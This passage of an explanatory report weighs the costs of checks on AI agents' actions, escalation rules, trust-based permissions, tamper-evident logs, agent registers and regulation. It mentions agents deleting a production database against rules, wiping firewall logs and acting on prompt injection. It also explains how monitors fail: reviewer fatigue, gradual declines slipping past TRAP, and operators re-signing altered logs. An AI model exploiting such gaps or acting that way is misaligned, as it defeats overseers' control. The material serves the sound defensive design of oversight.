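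A check costs *c* each time it runs. It detects a share *d* of harmful actions, so the expected loss from those it misses is *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. It also blocks a share *f* of harmless actions, and each wrongful block costs *k*. The expected cost with the check is therefore

*c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fk*

The check pays when this total is less than *pL*, which simplifies to

*pdL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fk*

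The left side is the harm the check prevents, and the right side is the cost of running the check plus the good work it stops. The rule assumes that a block prevents the whole loss and that the agent doesn't carry out the same action another way.

The next table compares a model check with a glance by a person. The model's error rates come from Anthropic's March test of auto mode on real overeager actions and ordinary calls. The human detection rate is the share of planted dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused. The remaining values are assumptions.

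| | Model check | Human glance |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm, *p* | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Detection rate, *d* | 0.83 | 0.136 |
| False-block rate, *f* | 0.004 | 0 |
| Cost of a wrongful block, *k* | $0.50 | No effect |
| Cost of the check, *c* | $0.002 | $0.333 |
| Pays when the loss exceeds | About $48 | About $24,500 |

For the model, the left side of the rule is 0.0001 × 0.83 × *L*, and the right side is 0.002 + 0.9999 × 0.004 × 0.50, or about $0.004. The two are equal when *L* is about $48. For the person, they are equal when *L* is 0.333 / (0.0001 × 0.136), or about $24,500.

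To break even, the human glance needs a loss about 500 times as large as the model check does, because it costs 83 times as much and detects about a sixth as much harm. The model check's cost includes its wrongful blocks, while the person is generously assumed never to block a harmless action or keep the agent waiting. The two detection rates come from different tests, but this makes little difference. On the commands that the testers saw, the classifier's detection rate was 89%, which would lower its threshold from $48 to $45.

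The cost of a wrongful block has a larger effect. If a block stops an overnight job and costs $20 instead of 50 cents, the model check pays for itself only above about $990.

### Forty harmless actions blocked

With these figures, 10,000 actions include one harmful action on average. The model check catches 83% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks one harmless action in 250, or about 40 of the 9,999 harmless ones. Harmless actions are so much more common that roughly 98% of the check's blocks are mistakes.

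Running the check 10,000 times costs $20 and the 40 wrongful blocks cost another $20, so it still saves money if the 0.83 harmful actions it stops would have cost more than $40. But a developer who handles the blocks will see about 48 false alarms for each real one. If the developer starts overriding blocks by habit, the check stops fewer harmful actions and the calculation no longer holds.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) traces all the false alarms in checks made by ordinary code to checks that compare an action with an incomplete reference. For example, a check against a list of known command options may reject a valid command whose option is missing from the list. Other checks are exact, meaning that an action that fails them is definitely wrong. A refund can't be valid, for instance, if its order number doesn't exist. An exact check never blocks a valid action and costs almost nothing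 to run, so the retailer can apply it to every action without estimating *p*.

### Changing the odds and the detection rate

The break-even loss rises as harm becomes rarer. The middle column below uses the error rates from Ji and colleagues' test on ambiguous requests, where auto mode stopped 19% of unsafe actions and blocked 19.8% of safe ones. The other assumptions stay the same.

| Probability of harm | Model check, Anthropic's rates | Model check, ambiguous requests | Human glance |
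|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $0.48 | $53 | $245 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $4.80 | $530 | $2,450 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $48 | $5,300 | $24,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $480 | $53,000 | $245,000 |

So the same product can have a threshold of $48 or $5,300, depending on which test better represents the work. Most of the difference comes from wrongful blocks, which cost ten cents per action at the higher rate, while running the check costs a fifth of a cent.

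The testers' detection rate fell from about 17% to about 5% over a long session. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, that drop raises the loss at which a human glance pays for itself from about $19,600 to $67,000.

A more careful review might take five minutes, cost $5 and catch 80% of harmful actions. No study has established the 80% figure, which is used here for comparison. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the careful review is worth its cost only when a harmful action would cost more than $62,500, so it is no better value than a glance from a tired reviewer. If one in 100 is harmful, that threshold falls to $625. Careful review is therefore worth its cost when something else has already selected the actions that are unusually likely to be harmful.

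### When no result would change the decision

The break-even rule compares checking with going ahead unchecked, but the agent could also decline to act. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes this option for agents that rely on facts stored in earlier sessions, such as a delivery address saved sixty days ago. Re-checking the address may waste time if the agent is sending printed documents, but may be sensible if it is sending something valuable.

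A check is provably worth nothing if the agent would make the same decision whatever the result. Suppose an agent has a parcel to send, and there is a 10% chance that the address is out of date. A parcel sent to the wrong address is lost, and declining to send it costs $10 in lost business. The agent can check the address for 50 cents, and the check is right 90% of the time.

If the check confirms the address, the chance that it is wrong falls from 10% to 1.2%. If the check contradicts the address, the chance rises to 50%. The best decision depends on the value of the parcel:

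- For a $15 parcel, the agent should send it without checking. Even after a contradiction, the expected loss is only $7.50, which is less than the $10 cost of declining. The agent would send the parcel either way, so the check has no value even if it is free.
- For a $200 parcel, the agent should check. After a confirmation, the expected loss is $2.44 and the agent should send it. After a contradiction, the expected loss is $100 and the agent should decline.
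- For a $1,000 parcel, the agent should decline without checking. Even after a confirmation, the expected loss is about $12, which is more than the cost of declining.

With these numbers, checking is best for parcels worth between about $26 and $770. The upper limit exists because the check is imperfect. If the check were always right, it would be worth using for any parcel above the lower limit, provided it cost less than $9 (the 90% chance of a good address multiplied by the $10 that declining would waste). An organisation with a weak check and a very large possible loss should therefore look for a better check or leave the action out of the agent's job.

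Wang and colleagues built a system based on this idea and tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents use tools such as messaging and phone settings. They ran each method three times on 640 test cases. The table's cost column covers all cases and gives the average cost of checks per case, in the test's own units. The other columns omit cases where the agent had proposed the wrong action from the start.

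| Method | Harmful action went ahead | Cost of checks | Some approved action went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 66.7% | 0 | 100% |
| Check everything available | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% |
| Choose all checks in advance | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% |
| Choose each check after the last result | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% |

Checking everything cost the most and still let through many harmful actions. That method had no rule for declining an action when the evidence remained weak, so it made poor use of the information it gathered. The adaptive system cost a third less than choosing the checks in advance.

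The results were weaker in AppWorld, a second simulated environment where the researchers transferred only the decision-making core. Harmful actions went ahead in 7.9% of cases. Agents completed 28.0% of tasks with the adaptive system, compared with 35.5% with no checks and 11.0% when they checked everything.

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues varied only the size of the loss. Their system checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. It went ahead with no harmful actions at the high level, but did so in 64.2% of cases at the medium level. A system that weighs the possible loss against the effort of checking will accept many losses rated tolerable, so the result depends heavily on who sets the ratings.

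### Errors that a check can remove

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) analyses a chain of agents in which each works from the previous one's output. In the model, an agent can inherit an error or make a new one, and a check on its input can catch only inherited errors.

Suppose one of the retailer's sub-agents looks up when a customer bought a kettle, and the main agent uses the date to calculate a refund. Checking the date can catch a mistake by the sub-agent, but not an arithmetic error the main agent makes afterwards.

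If each agent spoils a share *g* of its work and each check catches a share *ρ* of inherited errors, the share of bad output in a long chain settles at

*m* = *g* / (*g* + *ρ* − *gρ*)

With *g* at 5% and no checks, errors accumulate until all the output is bad. Checks that catch 80% of inherited errors reduce the share of bad output to 6.2%. Perfect checks reduce it only to 5%, because the remaining errors are all new. Money for a better check would probably be better spent making the agents more accurate.

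Anand and Singh also give a rule for upgrading from one check to a better one. The extra cost should be no more than

*λ*(1 − *g*)*μ*(*ρ*₂ − *ρ*₁)

where *λ* is the loss from an error, *μ* is the chance that the input is already wrong, and *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ are the detection rates of the two checks. If an error costs $100, 6% of inputs are wrong and *g* is 5%, raising the detection rate from 80% to 100% is worth $1.14 per item. If only 1% of inputs are wrong, it is worth 19 cents.

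The rule counts only the detection that a check adds, which can be very small. Because Anthropic's paid testers caught almost nothing that the classifier had missed, adding a human glance after the classifier raises detection by 0.57 percentage points. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a 33-cent glance at every action the classifier allows would pay for itself only if the average loss from a harmful action exceeded about $585,000.

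A check can also become less reliable without anyone noticing. Anand and Singh consider a cheap automated test that sometimes degrades and a dependable but more expensive reviewer. Under their assumptions, the organisation should use the cheap test while it is probably working properly. Once degradation seems likely enough, the organisation should switch to the reviewer, or to no check if the reviewer costs more than the errors it would remove.

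These results come from a simplified model that assumes agents make errors independently, which is doubtful when they share an underlying model. In six synthetic scenarios with equal spending, adapting to the state of the test reduced costs in some and made no difference in others. Anand and Singh state that their experiments are not evidence about deployed systems.

### Deny, allow or ask

An organisation can't work through these formulas for each action, so it needs a simpler procedure. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an approval gate that applies "deny" rules first, then "allow" rules, and sends everything else to a person. The rules depend on whether the action is reversible and how much damage it could do.

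The retailer could deny all exports of customer data. It could allow the agent to read the order it is working on and to issue small refunds within a daily budget. A large refund would need a manager's approval. Apology emails can't be recalled but rarely do much damage, so the retailer could allow them too, as long as they go to the address on the order.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general handbook, offers a stricter rule. An agent should ask if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds its spending limit. Because an apology can't be undone once it is sent, the agent would have to ask before every one. Huang and Zhou avoid this by considering both reversibility and impact, but somebody has to classify the actions. They warn that broad categories block safe actions and that very fine ones are hard to maintain. They don't test how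 well the gate works.

If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the retailer could use the break-even rule to allow actions with a possible loss below $48 and send the rest to a model. Adding the careful $5 review would pay only for possible losses above about $368,000, because the model would already have caught most of the harm. If one action in 100 is harmful, the review would pay above about $3,700. Both review thresholds assume that the reviewer and the model make mistakes independently.

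If the agent can estimate how likely it is to be right, it can also decide when to ask. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that an agent should ask when its probability of being right is below

1 − (cost of a person's time / cost of an error)

If each check takes 33 cents of a person's time and an error costs $33, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 99% sure its action is right. This assumes the person always judges the action correctly.

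*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops that assumption in a model where a junior agent can hand its work to a more capable senior one. After finishing the work, the junior should escalate if its confidence is below *q* − *γ*/*L*, where *q* is the senior's reliability, *γ* is the cost of escalating and *L* is the loss if the work is wrong. With a 95% reliable senior, a $1 cost and a $20 loss, the threshold is 90%. A larger loss raises the threshold towards 95%, but never above it. If the junior is 97% sure and its confidence is accurate, it should keep the work however large the loss, because the senior is more likely to be wrong.

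### A draft standard for graded checks

*Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) proposes a common format for such decisions. Like AADP, it is an Internet-Draft written by one person. Before an action, a system obtains a risk score and converts it into one of several ordered levels of assurance. For agent actions, these range from acting alone, through drafting an action for a person to confirm, to waiting for a person's authorisation. The system then records the score, the required level and whether the action met it.

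The draft leaves out how to calculate the risk score, which is the hardest part. Zagarella acknowledges that an attacker who can lower the score can weaken the check without triggering a refusal, and recommends watching for unexplained falls in the required level.

The draft also describes how to adjust the level over time. The requirement goes up immediately after a failed check and comes down only after the agent has performed well for a sustained period. Zagarella argues that this asymmetry makes sense because missing a dangerous event is worse than temporary extra checking.

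False alarms can make the recovery very slow. Suppose a check wrongly fails 0.4% of good work. An agent that needs 100 passes in a row has a 67% chance of getting them on the first attempt, but an agent that needs 500 has only a 13% chance. Zagarella warns about long recovery periods but reports no tests.

The draft is also inconsistent about what raises the requirement. A single failure is enough in one passage, but in another the pass rate must fall below a threshold. If the threshold is 95% of the last 100 checks, one failure in those 100 would raise the requirement under the first rule but not the second.

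### Permissions that change with trust

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulate a similar asymmetry. Their policy, TRAP, combines measures of an agent's trustworthiness, its stability and the risk of its situation into one score:

score = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

The score corresponds to one of six levels of authority. If it drops by more than 0.10 in a single step, the agent immediately falls to the matching level. To gain a level, the agent needs three consecutive scores that clear the next boundary by at least 0.05.

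Shihab and colleagues ran TRAP on 100 synthetic histories, each with a sudden 20-step decline followed by a recovery. On average, agents under TRAP had more authority than their score justified for 0.8 of the 20 steps, compared with 9.8 under a policy that required three consecutive scores before changing authority in either direction.

TRAP mostly failed when the same decline was gradual. If an agent's score falls from 0.53 to 0.22 in one step, TRAP reduces the agent from level 3 to level 1. If the score falls by the same amount in five equal steps, no single drop exceeds 0.10 and the agent stays at level 3. When Shihab and colleagues spread the decline over five steps, agents under TRAP kept too much authority for 18.9 of the 20 steps, compared with 10.1 under the symmetrical policy. They suggest adding a second trigger based on the score itself, but haven't tested it.

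This weakness could matter a great deal in practice, because an agent's performance may well decline slowly as its data or instructions go out of date. An attacker could also try to keep each change below the limit. The simulation contained no real agent, and its six levels did not correspond to real permissions, so its results can't be used to estimate how much harm such a policy would prevent.

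### Permissions that depend on current evidence

Shajari's system for trading agents bases each permission on claims about the agent instead of a single trust score. Each claim depends on evidence collected under stated conditions. If those conditions change, the evidence may no longer apply, even though nobody has shown it to be false.

In one test, the evidence covered normal markets, and the policy let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000. When the simulated market entered an unfamiliar state, the system removed permission for live trading, cut the maximum order to $1,000, and restricted the agent to proposing simulated trades for a person to approve. It restored the original permissions when the market returned to normal. Changing the dashboard's colour theme did not affect the permissions, because no evidence depended on it.

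The agent's authority depended on the policy as well as the evidence. In another test, using the same information about an unfamiliar market, a cautious policy allowed no live trading and limited orders to $1,000, while a more tolerant one allowed live trading to continue with a $5,000 limit. Each organisation still has to decide how much loss it will accept.

Recalculating an agent's authority took 3.6 microseconds on average. Shajari measured this in a different configuration from the trading tests. The measurement excluded network traffic, storage and gathering evidence, which would probably take most of the time. The tests confirm that the permissions change as designed, but they don't show that the changes prevent losses.

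### When nobody knows the odds

The probability of harm, *p*, is usually the least certain number in the calculation. If an agent has taken 10,000 actions without causing harm, a standard statistical rule gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a model check would pay for itself when the possible harm costs more than $16, instead of $48. Establishing that *p* is below one in a million would take about three million harmless actions, and the estimate would still miss any harm that nobody had noticed.

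The agent's own estimate can also be biased, and *Act or Escalate?* shows that a consistent error in either direction raises the expected cost. An overconfident agent acts when it should ask, while an underconfident one wastes people's time with needless questions. Wang and colleagues combine a model's stated confidence with facts such as the age and source of the information, then correct the result using past cases. Their system let harmful actions through in 65.8% of cases with the raw confidence scores and in none with fully corrected scores.

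An average rate of harm can also hide large differences between actions. Suppose one refund in 10,000 is harmful overall, but half of the harmful ones are among the 1% of refunds that follow customer messages containing suspicious text. In that group, one refund in 200 is harmful. The careful $5 review would be worth its cost there if a harmful refund lost the retailer more than $1,250. If the retailer reviewed every refund, the loss would have to exceed $62,500.

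Attackers make past frequencies even less reliable. A prompt injection that works once can be sent to the same agent a thousand times, so *p* may rise sharply after months without an incident. The possible loss from one action also understates the risk if the attacker can repeat it, as with the forty refunds that were each within the retailer's limit.

### Rare and very large losses

A detection rate counts every harmful action equally, however large the loss. Suppose nine harmful actions would cost $10 each and a tenth would cost $10,000. A check that catches only the nine small ones has a detection rate of 90% but prevents less than 1% of the loss. An organisation that fears a particular disaster should measure how often its check catches actions that would cause it, even if it has to plant examples to do so.

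Expected losses are also a poor guide when a single failure could close the business. A large cloud provider can average its losses over millions of deletions, but PocketOS had one production database, and a low average loss would not have helped it if Railway had been unable to recover the data. A small company may reasonably pay more for a check than the break-even rule suggests, just as people buy insurance that costs more than their expected claims.

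The check will still miss some harm. If an action could cost $10 million, *p* is one in 10,000 and the model catches 83% of harmful cases, the expected loss from the cases it misses is $170 per action. Unless the action is worth more than that, the agent shouldn't take it with only this check.

Reducing the loss may be cheaper than improving the detection rate. Suppose a deleted database would cost the retailer $100,000, but a 48-hour recovery period cuts the loss to $500 for the interruption. If one action in 10,000 causes this loss, the expected loss is five cents per action, so the 33-cent human glance would no longer pay, while the model check still would. The retailer can therefore save its reviewers' time by making more actions reversible.

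### Losses that fall on other people

A company that counts only its own losses may reject a check that is worthwhile when everyone's losses are counted. Suppose an email sent to the wrong person costs the retailer $20 in staff time and the customer $200 in distress and inconvenience. At an error rate of one in 10,000, the retailer's $20 loss is below the model check's $48 threshold, so the retailer would save money by skipping the check. The combined loss of $220 is well above the threshold.

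Wrongful blocks can also harm customers. The retailer might put its loss from a blocked refund at 50 cents because an employee can release it quickly, but the customer may wait several days for the money. Wang and colleagues point out that declining too often harms users with legitimate requests. They recommend documenting and auditing any losses that people enter by hand, because a wrong value changes which actions go ahead without causing a visible error.

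## Ownership, audit and legal duties

Someone at the retailer has to decide how much a misdirected email costs a customer. If that figure is too low, the agent's software will skip checks it should make, and nothing will look wrong. Correcting it requires someone responsible for the figure and others who can challenge it. The controls that provide for this are outside the agent's software: a register of agents, named owners, limits on who can change the rules, records that outsiders can verify, incident reports, audits and liability. Most of these controls are older than AI agents, and there is little evidence on how well they work for agents.

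### Registers and named owners

An agent that an employee sets up with her own password may never contact the policy engine. A register can reveal such agents. Each entry could list the agent's identity, purpose, tools, credentials and owner, and a date by which the owner must renew or retire it.

A register that people fill in by hand will miss the agents that matter most. Oswal and Cadeddu propose comparing several sources, such as the code that creates agents, the deployments that run them and the credentials issued to them. They look for disagreements between the sources. At the retailer, the comparison might produce this:

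| Agent | In the code | Running | Has a credential | In the register | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Stock forecast prototype | Yes | No | No | No | None for now |
| Returns pilot, ended in March | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Revoke the credential |
| Price checker | No | Yes | Yes | No | Find out who runs it |

Oswal and Cadeddu worry far more about cases like the price checker than about code that nobody has deployed. They have written software to scan for agents, but their running system doesn't use it yet.

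In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six national cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US also recommend a register. They advise organisations to compare it periodically with the agents that are running, and to refuse access to any agent or key not listed in it. Unlisted agents and keys are blocked only at services that check the register.

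Each entry needs a named owner because software cannot decide who should answer for a bad outcome. The agencies describe several agents making an error while jointly approving a payment or updating a record. Each agent did a small part of the work and the logs are fragmented, so nobody can easily tell which component caused the error. The owner is responsible for the result during the investigation and can also decide to retire the agent.

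Letting an agent use a person's login undermines both the register and the role of the owner. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains the OpenID Connect standard, compares this to giving a colleague your password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, says the practice is a particular problem in finance and health care, where organisations need to prove who carried out a transaction.

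### Who can change the rules

A policy engine enforces the rules it is given, including bad ones. Suppose the support manager's bonus depends on closing complaints quickly, and in December she raises the agent's refund limit from £100 to £500. Refunds of up to £500 now pass the check. The engine cannot detect the problem because the fault is in the policy itself.

The remedy is to separate the people who write the policy from those who benefit from exceptions to it. The finance department could own the refund limit. The manager could request a higher limit for December, but someone with no stake in her bonus would have to approve it, and the exception would expire in January. This takes some time, and a very small company may have nobody independent to ask.

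The six agencies apply separation of duties mainly to the agents. For example, they recommend separate roles for agents that coordinate work, agents that read data and agents that take actions. They would prohibit an agent from changing its own privileges, and they want designers or operators to decide when an action needs human approval. They do not discuss a manager who gains from a looser rule.

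The vendor of a control system also has a reason to make exceptions for its own software, which may need privileged access to customers' data. Oswal and Cadeddu put their system's internal agents through the same policy engine, kill switch and log as their customers' agents. The system also uses the network connection to verify that a caller is an internal agent before accepting an internal action. Oswal and Cadeddu note that this design removes privileged shortcuts but does not prove that the checks are correct.

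### A log that reveals tampering

If the finance department later disputes the December refunds, an ordinary log is weak evidence, because whoever runs it could have edited it. A tamper-evident log does not prevent edits, but it lets other people detect them. Oswal and Cadeddu's log works roughly as follows:

1. After each decision, the system writes a record in a standard form.
2. It combines the record with the hash of the previous entry and computes a new hash from the two.
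3. A key-management service signs the entry with a private key that belongs to that customer. The service returns signatures but never releases the key.
4. The system adds the entry to the end of the log. The next entry will include this entry's hash.
5. A separate program regularly recomputes the hashes and checks the signatures.

In simplified form, if *rₙ* is the *n*th record and *H* is the hash function, then

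*hₙ* = *H*(*hₙ*₋₁, *rₙ*)

Real hashes are much longer than the invented ones below.

| Entry | Record | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £60 refund allowed | `0000` | `7c1e` |
| 2 | £480 refund allowed | `7c1e` | `b204` |
| 3 | £35 refund allowed | `b204` | `19fa` |

If somebody changes the second refund to £48, the hash of entry 2 changes, perhaps to `e83d`, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, `b204`. To hide the change, the person would have to alter entry 3 and every later entry, and each alteration would invalidate a signature.

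An outside auditor can export the log and test it with independent software and the public key, without relying on the vendor's systems. If every test passes, the auditor knows which key signed the entries, what order they are in, and that none is missing from the middle. Missing entries at the end are harder to detect, because if somebody deletes the last of three entries, the first two still form a valid chain. The export therefore has to state which period it covers and whether it is complete. Oswal and Cadeddu report that they once got this wrong, and their software now marks an export as incomplete if it cannot confirm that the export is complete.

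The auditor cannot tell from the log whether the kettle was broken or whether an agent issued refunds without going through the policy engine.

The signatures also don't protect the log from the people who run it. An operator who can edit the database and use the signing service can change entry 2, recompute every later hash and have the service sign the new entries, all without a copy of the key. The new log passes every test, and only somebody with an earlier export can prove that entry 3 used to have the hash `19fa`. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge this weakness.

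The retailer could reduce it by sending the latest hash to an outside auditor every night. The hash depends on every earlier entry, so the operator could then change only the current day's entries without contradicting the auditor's copy. The auditor would have to keep the hashes and compare them with the log. Internal verification alone is not enough, since Oswal and Cadeddu's own verifier failed unnoticed for fifty days.

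An audit should cover more than the log. An outside auditor can check whether the refund limit makes sense, whether December's exception expired, and whether a sample of refunds matches the warehouse's records. The agencies recommend regular third-party reviews of highly privileged systems and simulated attacks on agents. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, gives auditors a framework for such questions. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*, a vendor's blog post, notes that the standard is a governance standard, not a technical control. A company could therefore have good procedures on paper but no way to stop its agent.

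### Incident reports

A check that blocks a harmful action protects one company, but others that use the same agent learn nothing from it. The victims of a successful attack may not know about it either. Cloudflare, for instance, did not learn that thieves had taken its support cases until three days after Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the stolen tokens.

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for handling incidents that occur while organisations train or evaluate agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says they define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become one. The deletion at PocketOS seems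 to fit the definition, since nobody had asked for it and it broke the company's safety rules.

An action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, because an attacker directed it. If a hidden instruction led the retailer's agent to email out the customer list, the retailer would have a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident. A company that recorded only control incidents would miss one of the main ways agents do harm.

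The ten AI incident response practices from NIST, NSA and CISA include drills, severity scores, channels for reports from outsiders and independent external auditors. An organisation's leaders should be satisfied with the remaining risk before training or testing starts or resumes. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* confirms that all ten are voluntary, including notifying the government. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims exposed.

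Some reporting duties already apply whether or not an agent was involved. In the UK and the EU, a company that discovers a personal data breach generally has 72 hours to notify the data-protection regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company would almost certainly have to report the leaked customer list.

### Liability

Liability can compensate customers when a check fails, and it also changes which checks a company finds worthwhile. In the earlier example, a misdirected email cost the retailer $20 and the customer $200, and a model check paid for itself only if the retailer's loss per misdirected email was above $48. If the retailer had to compensate every customer in full, its loss would be $220 and it would have reason to run the check. But if only one customer in ten noticed the error and claimed, the retailer's average loss would be $20 + 0.1 × $200 = $40,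 and it would still save money by skipping the check.

Courts have decided few cases about agents. The best-known related decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected this. The decision concerned a small claim about wrong information and does not bind other courts, but a company would struggle to make the same argument about an agent that it had given a payment credential.

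It is less clear how the loss should be divided among the company that uses an agent, the agent's vendor and the model's developer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. It lets individuals claim for certain kinds of harm without proving negligence. The directive excludes data used for professional purposes, so a business in PocketOS's position would have to rely on its contracts instead.

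### What the six cyber agencies ask for

CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance on 1 May and described its contents as recommendations. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

They recommend limiting each agent's privileges to the exact resources, operations and time its task needs. They would replace permanent credentials with temporary ones, issue credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them, and withdraw extra rights as soon as a sub-task ends. In one of their scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at launch. An attacker who compromises a minor tool can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because the agent's identity is genuine.

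Human approval should come before high-impact actions. The agencies ask organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Their examples of actions that a person should review or approve include system resets, outgoing network connections and deletion of critical records. Read literally, "outgoing network connections" could cover every email the retailer's agent sends, which would create so many prompts that reviewers become careless. For moderate-risk actions, the agencies suggest approval by several agents instead of a person.

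The agencies' most extensive recommendations cover monitoring. Organisations should record tool calls, privilege changes, memory and internal reasoning, and use several independent systems to compare agents' reports with the logs. Agents should have no write access to the logs, and a person should review any request to delete them. The agencies illustrate the risk with another scenario, in which an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies concede that full logs can be very large and repetitive, which makes useful signals hard to find.

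They ask organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, and to assign responsibility for errors, but do not specify who should hold it.

The guidance recommends an automatic check on every action but does not ask for a person or a second model to judge each one. The agencies recommend verifying identity and authorisation through a "centralised policy decision point for each request". They also warn against evaluating permissions only once, at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an old decision that allowed access. In their example, an agent that handles support tickets relies on stored authorisation decisions, which lets an attacker reach account functions and then the agents that handle billing and refunds.

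### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST is developing more detailed advice on how to build such controls. In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents inside companies. They suggested covering agents used for office work, security operations, and software development and deployment, but not agents from untrusted outside sources.

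Much of the paper consists of questions. Booth and colleagues ask, for example, how to define least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, how to link an agent's action to a person's authorisation so that neither can later be denied, and how to make logs tamper-proof and verifiable. Comments on the paper closed on 2 April.

In its August post, which drew on the comments, NIST criticised shared logins, permanent keys and broad access, and warned that too many approval requests lead people to click "allow" by reflex. In September, NIST outlined a demonstration of agent identity in software development and operations, according to *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, a FedScoop opinion piece by a security vendor's chief executive.

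The latest major publication is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), released on 27 October. It sets out ten design principles, summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. People should become involved when the stakes are higher. An agent's permissions should not depend on what it chooses to attempt, and the system should keep a tamper-evident log of its actions that the agent cannot edit. An operator may still be able to alter a log that the agent cannot, as the example above showed.

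The principles cover consumer as well as company uses, so the project's scope has grown since February. NIST acknowledges that standards and technology do not yet meet all ten principles. It plans demonstrations and then a practice guide with example designs. NIST now uses "SI agents" in the project's title because a September executive order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

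### Singapore's framework

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It has four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users take responsibility.

The authority advises organisations to consider how much error a task can tolerate, what data and systems the agent can reach, and whether its actions are reversible. They should then limit the agent's tools and give it an identity linked to a person or department. The framework covers the division of responsibility more fully than the six agencies do. It distinguishes between senior decision-makers, product teams, security staff and users within a company, and recommends contracts that settle the duties of outside suppliers.

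The authority recommends requiring human approval at chosen checkpoints, such as payments, permanent deletions and unusual behaviour. It also recommends testing whether this oversight keeps working, since reviewers can come to trust an agent too much. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is legally binding, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and machinery. The Act has no separate category for agents, so the classification depends on what an agent does. An agent that answers customer complaints and issues refunds would probably not be high-risk,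 but one that ranks job applicants normally would be.

The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

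Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each action. Its closest requirement covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but it does not require those logs to be tamper-evident.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses. An amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

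### Which documents bind anyone, and what compliance costs

| Document | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|
| Six agencies' guidance, May 2026 | Nobody |
| NIST's concept paper and ten principles, 2026 | Nobody |
| NIST, NSA and CISA incident practices, October 2026 | Nobody |
| Singapore's framework, January 2026 | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it or agree to it in a contract |
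| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK and EU data-protection law | Organisations that handle personal data, now |

Voluntary documents can still influence a contract or a security review. Zuplo, which sells products in this area, expects large customers to start asking suppliers about these controls, and many suppliers may not be ready. It cites a survey by Kiteworks, another such vendor, in which 63% of organisations could not limit agents to a stated purpose and 60% could not quickly stop one that misbehaved.

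There are only recommendations for registers, named owners and the separation of duties among staff. The six agencies give no figures for what their advice costs or how much harm it prevents. The closest evidence on effectiveness comes from IBM's 2025 research on data breaches, cited in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026). Organisations with a lot of ungoverned "shadow AI" (tools that staff use without approval) paid $670,000 more per breach on average. This figure covers AI tools in general, not just agents, and the link may not be causal, because organisations that lose track of their AI may also have weaker security in other ways.

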